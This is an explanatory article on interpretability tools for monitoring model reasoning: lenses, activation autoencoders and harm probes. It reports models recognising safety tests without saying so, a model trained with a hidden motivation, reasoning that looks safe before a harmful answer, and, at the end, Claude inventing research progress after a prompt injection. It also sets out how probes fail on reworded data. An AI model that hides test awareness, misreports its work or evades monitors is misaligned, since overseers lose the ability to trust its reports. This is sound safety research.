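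Nanda was persuaded that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens, and he and his students reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations an investigator had not considered for odd behaviour. He also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if the lens did not help in a given investigation.

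In one failed replication attempt, a self-described beginner rebuilt the lens for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, averaging over 30 sequences instead of 1,000. On 60 new prompts, the rebuilt lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further on. Recalculating the small model's lens with 150 sequences did not change the outcome.

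The small sample is a weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten prompts were enough for Claude. The choice of test matters more, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, and the replication did not test whether it could find unstated intermediate concepts. The poor results on later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the lens includes effects on those tokens by design. GPT-2 may also be unusual, since the logit lens works particularly well on it and the larger of the two versions tested has only 355 million parameters. The experiment is a good reason to test the lens before relying on it in a small model, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

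### What a list of words leaves out

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is limited to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader must combine. They add that some abstract concepts may be spread thinly over many tokens, which would make them hard to read from the lens.

A list also doesn't show how its words relate. If a readout contains "dog", "poison" and "owner", the model may represent an owner who is afraid that a dog has eaten poison, or an owner who wants to poison a dog. The list is the same in both cases, although they are very different for a safety analyst.

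The directions behind the words may take part in representing such relations even though the list does not show them. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this in an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters by removing the ten strongest lens directions for each prompt. At the token naming an entity, this produced a deficit of 0.284 in binding, the matching of concepts to their roles. The minimum deficit for counting the directions as causally involved, set in advance, was 0.05. Two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens, gave deficits of 0.334 and 0.297.

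Some readouts make no sense even in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these contain noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise, and they have not measured how often this happens. An analyst who finds an unreadable cell therefore can't conclude that nothing important is there.

The lens also cannot represent most of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations by adding up a small number of lens directions, typically about 25. These combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

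The part of an activation that the lens cannot express can determine what a model does. In one case from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the readout at a key position showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Swapping the part the lens could express left the model's acceptance rate at 45.0 to 46.7%, compared with 46.7% at baseline. Swapping only the rest, which an analyst reading those words would have missed, reduced the rate to zero.

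### Longer words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions for concepts with longer names. One of them, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and adjusted the result to isolate what distinguishes the word from the others. On a question whose unstated intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens showed only "phot", while the template lens ranked the full word first.

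The template lens learns from contexts in which a word comes next, so it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It can also find only the words on its list, and adding each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The oracle lens does not need a list. It uses one model trained to convert phrases into template vectors and another trained to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. At a position in faulty code, before the function returned its result, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. In Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in the activations, after a standard rescaling.

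### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published two months before the Jacobian lens, presents a way to describe an activation in whole sentences. The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

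Nobody has correct descriptions to train the verbalizer on, because nobody knows exactly what an activation represents. Anthropic instead trained the verbalizer and reconstructor together to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original. The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain the information in that activation. The descriptions became more informative during training. In one example, the descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it wrote the word.

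Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In a simulation that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude's written reasoning expressed no such suspicion.

In a coding test where Claude could take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, descriptions indicated test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

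The low rate in real conversations shows that the verbalizer does not describe every text as a test. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, and the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. It might infer that a text is a test from an activation that represents only the text's topic and style. In that case, it would report test awareness that the model under study does not have. Nanda is not fully convinced that the method detects test awareness well, though he thinks it probably picks up something.

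In a second experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors then had to identify the motivation without access to the training data that had created it. Auditors with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while those without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

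The main danger is that a description can be false. In one case, the verbalizer's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the original text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning or intentions is much harder to catch because there is no text to check it against.

The training method may encourage such inventions. Since the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, they could develop a private code in which mentioning a jacket helps the reconstructor set certain numbers correctly, even though the activation has nothing to do with clothing. The description would then score well but mislead a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues think the oracle lens is less prone to this because they trained its reconstructor in advance and kept it fixed. However, this makes the reconstruction considerably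 less accurate.

Anthropic therefore looks for themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and tries to confirm findings with other methods. The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer at every position of a thousand-token chain of thought would take 300,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only a few matrix multiplications per position, so it is far more practical for scanning whole transcripts.

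## Probes that follow a safety property through the reasoning

Lenses and autoencoders produce words, and an analyst must decide which of them matter. With a probe, the researcher chooses the property first, such as whether the model is about to give a harmful answer. The probe outputs one number per activation, so software can track the property through thousands of tokens and raise an alarm when the number gets too high. However, a probe detects whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be the property the researcher intended.

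### Linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, until p is high for labelled examples with the property and low for the others.

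A concept direction requires only averages. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of examples without the property from the average of those with it:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The score for a new activation is usually its cosine with v.

The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two groups. Suppose the first number in a two-number activation reflects harm and the second reflects whether the text is phrased as an instruction. If both groups contain the same number of instructions, their averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), which gives v = (2, 0), a direction that reflects only harm. If only the harmful examples are instructions, the averages might be (3, 4) and (1, 1), which gives v = (2, 3), a direction that reflects phrasing more than harm. A trained probe can also learn to rely on phrasing in this way.

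Tracking a property through reasoning also requires labels for parts of a chain of thought. Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 52,473 sentences that four reasoning models wrote in response to harmful prompts. The labels cover 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern or speculating about the user's motive. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour and applied these directions token by token to a Llama-based reasoning model. A harmful prompt produced high scores on several safety behaviours throughout the reasoning. A question about a gift for a ten-year-old girl also scored highly on "flag prompt as harmful", but only during the first few tokens.

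The labels describe the written reasoning. Chacón Menke and colleagues assume that the same directions would detect a behaviour that the model does not put into words, but leave testing this to future work. Some behaviours are also rare in writing; for example, the annotator used the label for intending to comply with a harmful request only 168 times.

### Choosing a layer or combining several

Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by testing every layer on examples kept out of training. Chacón Menke and colleagues scored each layer by how much higher the cosine was, on average, for sentences with a behaviour than for sentences without it. Middle layers scored best for all 20 behaviours, so the team averaged the readings from layers 13, 14 and 15.

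Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found a similar pattern for harmful answers in a 32-layer model. The AUROC of a pooled probe rose from 64% at the first layer to 95% at layer 13 (counting from zero), then fell to 91% at the last. At most layers from the eighth onward, the probe scored within a few points of its best, so the exact choice of layer mattered little on this dataset.

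Instead of choosing one layer, they trained a probe on every second layer from partway up the model and combined the scores:

p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + c)

Each s is the score from one layer. Training sets the weights α and the constant c along with the probes. For Qwen3-8B, this took 1.6 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 44.8 hours for training separate probes on all 36 layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues claim only that the combination removes the need to search for the best single layer, not that it performs better than that layer.

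### Why one token is not enough

The simplest way to monitor reasoning is to apply the probe to each new token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. An alarm based on this score would switch on and off throughout the text. One likely reason for the variation is that activations at neighbouring tokens serve different functions. For example, the activation at a comma need not repeat a fact from an earlier token, because attention can retrieve it.

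Pooling combines the readings from all tokens so far. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probe, a small neural network first converts each activation into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent vector. Pooling then combines these vectors, treating each number, or dimension, separately, and a linear formula turns the pooled vector into a score.

In a toy version, the latent vector has two dimensions. The first is high when the model works out a harmful method, and the second is high when it considers refusing. The score is 4 times the first minus 3 times the second, minus 2, and σ converts this score to a probability of a harmful answer.

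| Token | Latent vector | Newest token only | Average so far | Maximum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 12% | 34% | 88% |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1% | 15% | 27% |

The newest-token reading immediately loses the evidence from token 2. The average keeps it but dilutes it, and after a thousand tokens, one new token would hardly change the average. The cumulative maximum keeps the highest value each dimension has reached, so the pooled vector remains (1, 0) at token 3. The probability can still fall, as it does at token 4, because the second dimension has a negative weight.

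Neither kind of pooling accounts for order. If tokens 2 and 4 changed places, so that considering refusal came before working out the method, the maximum would still end at 27% and the average at 15%. In a real model, the swap would also change the activations, because each one reflects the text before it. The path to the final value may contain useful information, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues went on to test this.

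### Seven reasoning models

They studied a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They tried to predict from activations during the prompt and the chain of thought whether the final answer would be harmful. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judged the answers.

WildGuard also labeled the written reasoning. In 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, it labeled the reasoning safe but the answer harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful, but the mismatched labels don't prove that the text misdescribed the model's computation. In one example, a user asked for prank call ideas. The model wrote that the pranks should be harmless, then suggested posing as a stranded hiker in need of help. It may simply have misclassified this prank as harmless.

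The researchers trained the probes on four kinds of data. The kind that took the least effort to produce used existing labelled conversations inserted into a fixed template ending with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". The kind that took the most effort used each model's own reasoning and answers. Across all seven models and four kinds of data, last-token probes had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling. The last-token probe was the worst of the three in all 28 combinations of model and data.

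For comparison, three language models read the written reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The table shows the AUROC of the best of these judges for each model, alongside that of the probes trained on templates.

| Model | Best text judge | Last token | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.2% | 68.4% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 53.0% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
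| Qwen3-8B | 83.3% | 70.4% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8% | 74.7% | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8% | 61.7% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 75.0% | 85.6% | 95.3% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.1% | 79.8% | 90.3% | 81.7% |

The pooled probes beat the text judges on every model, but the comparison favours the probes, which could use activations from the user's prompt while the judges saw only the reasoning. The probes also learned from thousands of labelled examples, and the judges had none.

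The benefit of pooling is clearer, because the last-token and average-pooling probes use the same type of classifier, so the 19-point gap between them comes from pooling. The max-pooling probe uses a different, neural classifier, so its small average lead is hard to interpret. On the two Gemma models, it did about 9 points worse than average pooling and hardly better than the last-token probe. The researchers still preferred it because it separated harmful from harmless answers widely, with median scores of 0.80 and 0.005.

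Training data also affects how poorly last-token probes perform. They averaged 70.5% when trained on templates and 85.5% when trained on the models' own reasoning. Max-pooled probes improved much less, from 92.1% to 96.0%, so with pooling, templates worked almost as well as the models' own reasoning and were easier to produce.

### What the path of the score adds

The scores from the cumulative-maximum probe form a sequence called its trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues calculated 55 features of each trajectory, including its slope, its largest fall and the ratio of its final value to its peak. They trained a second classifier on these features and compared it with the static probe, which uses only the final score. For harmful answers, the most informative features described where the score settled at the end.

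The trajectory classifier helped most where the static probe was weak. The researchers tested every pairing of four training datasets with four test datasets on all seven models. In the 34 cases where the static probe scored below 70%, the trajectory classifier always did better, by 21.7 points on average. In the 49 cases where the static probe scored 80% or more, the average gain was zero, and the trajectory classifier was significantly worse in 14 of them. Selecting the cases where one method did worst always makes the other look better, but this is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gain.

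The static probe did worst on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 86.2% on test examples from the same source but 30.7% on another dataset, Aegis. This is worse than guessing because the probe usually ranked harmless answers as more dangerous than harmful ones. The Gemma-4-31B probe fell to 46.2%, while the probes for the other five models scored between 72.0% and 87.5%.

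A trajectory classifier trained only on WildGuardMix raised the 30.7% to 80.2%, and one trained on Aegis raised it to 93.3%. So the sequence of scores contained useful information even though the last score was misleading. But testing the static probe only on familiar data would not have revealed this failure to a developer.

Trajectories helped less with the samples that motivated the study, in which safe-looking reasoning came before a harmful answer. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of safe answers. Of 508 such samples, the static probe caught 38.4% and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These detections are still useful because WildGuard had judged all of this reasoning safe, but some may come from the user's prompt rather than from anything hidden in the reasoning.

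The method was also less reliable outside safety. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used it to predict wrong answers to maths problems, the static probes scored 66 to 76% on one dataset and 31 to 76% on another. Trajectory features did not improve the scores across the two datasets for the Llama and Qwen models.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

A monitor that works early could stop a model before it writes anything harmful. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how early such a monitor can work in five open reasoning models. All five were safety-trained models later fine-tuned on reasoning, which made them less likely to refuse.

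The researchers gave the models only harmful requests, so they counted an answer as unsafe if it complied. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer at that point, and labelled the partial chain by whether the answer was safe. They trained the probe on last-layer activations at the final token of the latest sentence, first compressing each activation to 50 numbers to reduce the risk of overfitting to a small training set.

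Chan and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. They counted safe answers as positives because these were usually rarer. The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model s1.1 on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

| Method | Input | F1 |
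|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | activations | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | written reasoning | 52.1 |
| StrongReject's own harm classifier | written reasoning | 51.8 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned for the task | written reasoning | 43.6 |
| Random guessing | none | 27.0 |

In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. Students who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who studied none. In interviews, they said they relied on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. The text could also be misleading, since a model might write that a request was illegal and then fulfil it anyway.

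On the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had a higher F1 than a text classifier, but the classifier scored higher, 61.1 to 54.2, on a measure that does not depend on a single threshold. On the distilled Qwen model, the two scored about the same on that measure. Some of the probe's lead in F1 on these models may therefore come from a better-placed threshold rather than better information.

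The researchers tested early prediction on chains with a budget of 4,000 tokens. A probe given 30 to 40 sentences predicted the answer the model would give 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. With five sentences or fewer, the F1 for such distant predictions was 35 to 40. Probes trained on complete chains did better on partial chains than probes trained specifically for early prediction.

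Chan and colleagues' probe had an F1 of about 50 before the first sentence of reasoning, and this rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Similarly, Chrabąszcz and colleagues' trajectory classifier averaged 90.6% AUROC after 5% of the reasoning and 94.4% after all of it. Much of the signal was therefore available almost from the start. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model may largely decide early whether to comply and then mostly elaborate on that decision. Another possible explanation is that the model is more likely to refuse some requests than others, whatever it writes in its reasoning.

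Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the chain to make reliable predictions. They tested only refusals of harmful requests, in models without safety training for their reasoning. They also note that the link between activations and answers may be correlational rather than causal.

### Concept Walk and injected errors

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an internal safety signal changes when the reasoning does. Its method, Concept Walk, follows one concept direction from one reasoning step to the next. The researchers applied it to Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or after a chain of thought, using playlist requests to a music assistant.

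They made pairs of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording and calculated a difference-of-means direction for each candidate layer and token position. They then chose the direction whose removal most reduced refusals of unsafe requests while barely changing the model's output on safe ones, and whose addition made the model refuse safe requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress particular output words.

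For each reasoning step, they averaged the activations of its tokens and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the safety direction. Then they replaced a step near the middle with a fluent but mistaken one and had the model continue from there. They called a case hard if the final decision changed, since the model seemed to depend on its written reasoning, and easy if the decision stayed the same.

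For safe requests, the injected step was typically a claim that the request broke the rules and that the model should not answer. In a hard case, a request for classic rock songs, the safety signal changed and stayed different for the rest of the reasoning, and the decision changed too. In an easy case, a request for a bar crawl playlist, the signal jumped briefly, then returned to its earlier course. The model wrote that a playlist is a common request and continued. Li and colleagues report the same contrast between hard and easy cases across their two datasets, which contained 752 safe requests after filtering.

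They interpret the lasting change as a sign that the model uses its written reasoning. But the method of sorting cases already makes this result likely. Hard cases are defined as those in which the model refused a safe request, and its text kept discussing refusal after the injected step. The direction was also the one that most strongly controlled refusal. The sustained signal may show only that a model writing about refusal has refusal-related activations, which a reader could infer from the text.

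Another weakness is that Li and colleagues calculated the direction while the model answered directly, then applied it to activations from its reasoning mode. If the model represents safety differently while reasoning, the scores could be too high or too low, or could reflect something other than safety. Comparing the original chain with the altered one reduces this problem, because both are scored with the same direction in the same mode, but the direction might still respond to refusal phrases in one mode and to danger in the other. Li and colleagues suggest calculating a separate direction for each mode. They also urge caution about their results for unsafe requests, where few hard cases remained.

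### Probes that learn the wording

The strongest evidence against harm probes comes from tests on data unlike their training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the datasets used in training but fell sharply on other datasets. One probe for Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark.

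A badly placed threshold can't explain that result. At the same threshold, the probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another unfamiliar dataset, a higher rate than for the harmful prompts.

Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so the probes could have succeeded there without recognising harm. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts to remove the instruction-like wording, the probes' accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%.

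The probes also wrongly flagged between 40 and 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Changing the layer did not help much. On one unfamiliar dataset, probes for Llama-3.1-8B detected 23% of harmful prompts from the first layer, 32% from a middle layer and 42% from the last.

The models may still represent harm despite these failures. Wang and colleagues asked smaller versions of the three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The training data probably caused much of the probes' failure. Each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, which differed in style as well as harmfulness, as in the example where v came out as (2, 3). Pairs of prompts with matching wording, like those in Concept Walk, remove some of the stylistic differences that a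 probe could detect instead of harm.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three harm benchmarks for probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that this layer already contains safety information that simple classifiers can use. Such scores are hard to interpret without a word-counting baseline and a test on unfamiliar data, because the probes in Wang and colleagues' study also looked excellent until both checks were applied.

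Wang and colleagues tested only prompts, so their results do not show how often probes fail in the same way on a chain of thought. Reasoning adds its own surface cues, such as the stock phrases models often write about policies and refusals. The Gemma probe that fell to 30.7% on Aegis used activations from both the reasoning and the prompt, so including the reasoning did not prevent poor performance on unfamiliar data.

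## What a readout proves about the model's computation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for something tasteless to put in a colleague's coffee. While the model reasons, a lens shows "poison" in the middle layers, and an analyst concludes that the model is planning to help with a poisoning. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The score for "poison" is high at this layer and token.
2. The score reflects the activation, not something the lens or probe learned in training.
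3. Later computation uses the information.
4. The model uses it for the unsafe end.

The readout itself supports only the first premise, and even that requires a baseline.

### Scores need a baseline

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude to think about a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying a sentence. The concept often reached the top of the Jacobian lens's readout. It almost never did without the instruction, so noise in the lens can't explain the result.

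A baseline prompt should also contain the same words as the test prompt. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether the open model Qwen3.6-27B represents a passage's language more strongly when a task requires it. One task used a table linking languages to symbols, with entries such as "Spanish → 7". Leaving the table out of the comparison prompts inflated the measured effect by 26%, because the lens was partly detecting the language name printed in the table. Mazaheri therefore put the same table in every prompt. In the coffee example, if the user had written the word "poison", the readout might show only that the model had read it.

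The choice of scale can also change which layer shows the largest effect. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the percentile ranks of the first and twenty-fifth tokens differ by only 0.0001. The effect Mazaheri measured was largest at layer 26 on the percentile scale, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks more clearly.

### Information in the activation or in the probe

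A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", every "cat" counted as an adverb. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag went with which word.

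Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 to 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify. Researchers who choose a layer for a safety probe by accuracy alone could be misled in the same way.

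A high score on random labels doesn't always discredit a probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, although the other tests suggested that the probe was the best. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain random labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag, so it can contain the tag indirectly.

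Wang and colleagues found that harm probes relied on phrasing. Control tasks would not have revealed this either, because the activations did represent phrasing. Phrasing would not have predicted randomly assigned labels, so the probes would have done badly on the control task and looked selective.

Models that describe activations in sentences can also fail by reconstructing the original prompt from the activation and inferring an answer from the reconstructed prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem severe and widespread.

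### From readable to used

A model can carry information that has no effect on its answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four kinds of task using short passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four. When they swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The swap left the other two kinds of task almost unchanged. Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

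Mazaheri's probe identified a passage's language 57.5% of the time even when the task did not require identifying it, compared with at most 9.0% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The strength of a readout is also a poor guide to how much the model uses the information. Interventions on three components changed the lens readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

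Testing for use therefore requires changing the activation. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1) and the concept direction is v = (2, 0). Researchers commonly use three kinds of intervention:

- Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. The formula is h − (h·v / v·v) v, which here gives (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). If the behaviour changes, the model probably depended on what the ablation removed.
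- Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation, h + αv. With α = 1, the result is (5, 1). If the behaviour shifts as expected, the direction can influence it.
- Activation patching copies all or part of an activation from another run. If the activation in that run is (−1, 4), copying only the part along v gives (−1, 1). If the output moves towards that of the other run, the copied part contains information that the model can use.

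An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the answer another way. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

Patching can show that a model is able to use some information, but this does not establish that the model did use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the correct answer. A linear probe could often distinguish these activations from the rest, with an average AUROC of 84% for Llama and 80%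 for Qwen.

For each question, they then built a direction from the activations that had worked, minus half the average of those that had not. Rotating the final prompt activation onto this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. On one arithmetic problem, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning, but gave the correct answer, 48, after the rotation. The reasoning run therefore contained information that could lead to 48, even though its final answer was 80.

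Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to select the activations and tested each direction on the question it came from, so the 85% does not mean that the model could have found these directions itself. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left Llama's accuracy at 46%.

### The swap experiments

Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to test whether Claude uses the content their lens can read. A swap measures how strongly an activation points along the lens vectors for two words, then exchanges them and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the first experiment, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the new word reached Claude's top five predictions in 88% of trials.

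They then derived a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps with each. The swaps succeeded in 59% of trials with the lens-vector part and in 5% with the remainder.

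This result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words, so swapping them should change which word it produces. A second experiment avoids much of this problem because the swapped word is not the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

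The table compares the naming task with a larger set of 90 two-step prompts. A naming swap succeeded if the new word reached the top five predictions, while a two-step swap had to make the new answer the top prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
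| Remainder, with the lens-readable part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder has an effect on its own. Later layers could read a concept from the remainder and write it back in a form the lens can read. When the researchers blocked this route, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude used the animal to work out the number. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of "6", so that the animal swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

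These experiments are good evidence that Claude reasons with some of the concepts the lens shows. The part the lens cannot read can also matter, since it controlled the model's behaviour in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*.

### When the test changes the model

An intervention can also change how a model reaches its answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied three-digit additions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They altered a number in the written working and checked whether the next number changed to match. It did in only 39.3% of cases on average. This could mean that the model often doesn't use its written working, or that it normally relies on each step and switches to another method only when it detects an error.

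Kang and colleagues inserted an altered number into the model's activations at different layers. The model mostly followed the altered number when they inserted it between layers 5 and 19, but mostly kept its original answer when they inserted it earlier or later. They suggest that an early change leaves the model time to detect the error and work around it, while a late change comes after the model has settled on an answer. As they predicted, the model relied more on the altered number when they forced it to use attention patterns from runs without errors. Altering the model's written steps to test whether it uses them can therefore make it stop using them.

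An intervention can also cause the opposite error by producing an effect that does not occur in ordinary runs. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways. It can also break the computation. Mazaheri copied activations between prompts with four possible answers and checked whether the model switched to the answer that the copied information implied. If copying only breaks the computation, the model guesses and still gives that answer 25% of the time. In one experiment, Mazaheri got six false positives by comparing the answer's rate after copying with its rate in an untouched run, where it should almost never appear. Mazaheri fixed this by checking whether the implied answer came up more often than the other wrong answers.

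Interventions are also harder to interpret when the model writes many tokens afterwards. If researchers suppress the direction for "test", the model may write "this looks like a test" less often, and its later reasoning then continues from a text without that sentence. The missing sentence alone could change the model's behaviour, so the experiment would not show that a silent belief controlled it. The two-step questions largely avoid this problem because the researchers measured the next token. In longer runs, researchers could keep the written text fixed, or compare the intervention with one that only bans the words from the output.

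### "Poison" before a refusal

Suppose the coffee example passes every test so far: the score for "poison" is well above the baseline, the activation contains the concept, and removing it changes the reply. The model may still be about to refuse, since it has to recognise the poison to identify what is wrong with the request. The analyst's conclusion would then be false even though the first three premises are true.

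Alarming words appear in a readout when a model is assessing a danger. In an audit described by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The researchers interpret these words as a sign that Claude recognised a prompt injection, not that it planned to commit fraud. The reply was still not honest, because Claude ignored the results and reported invented research progress.

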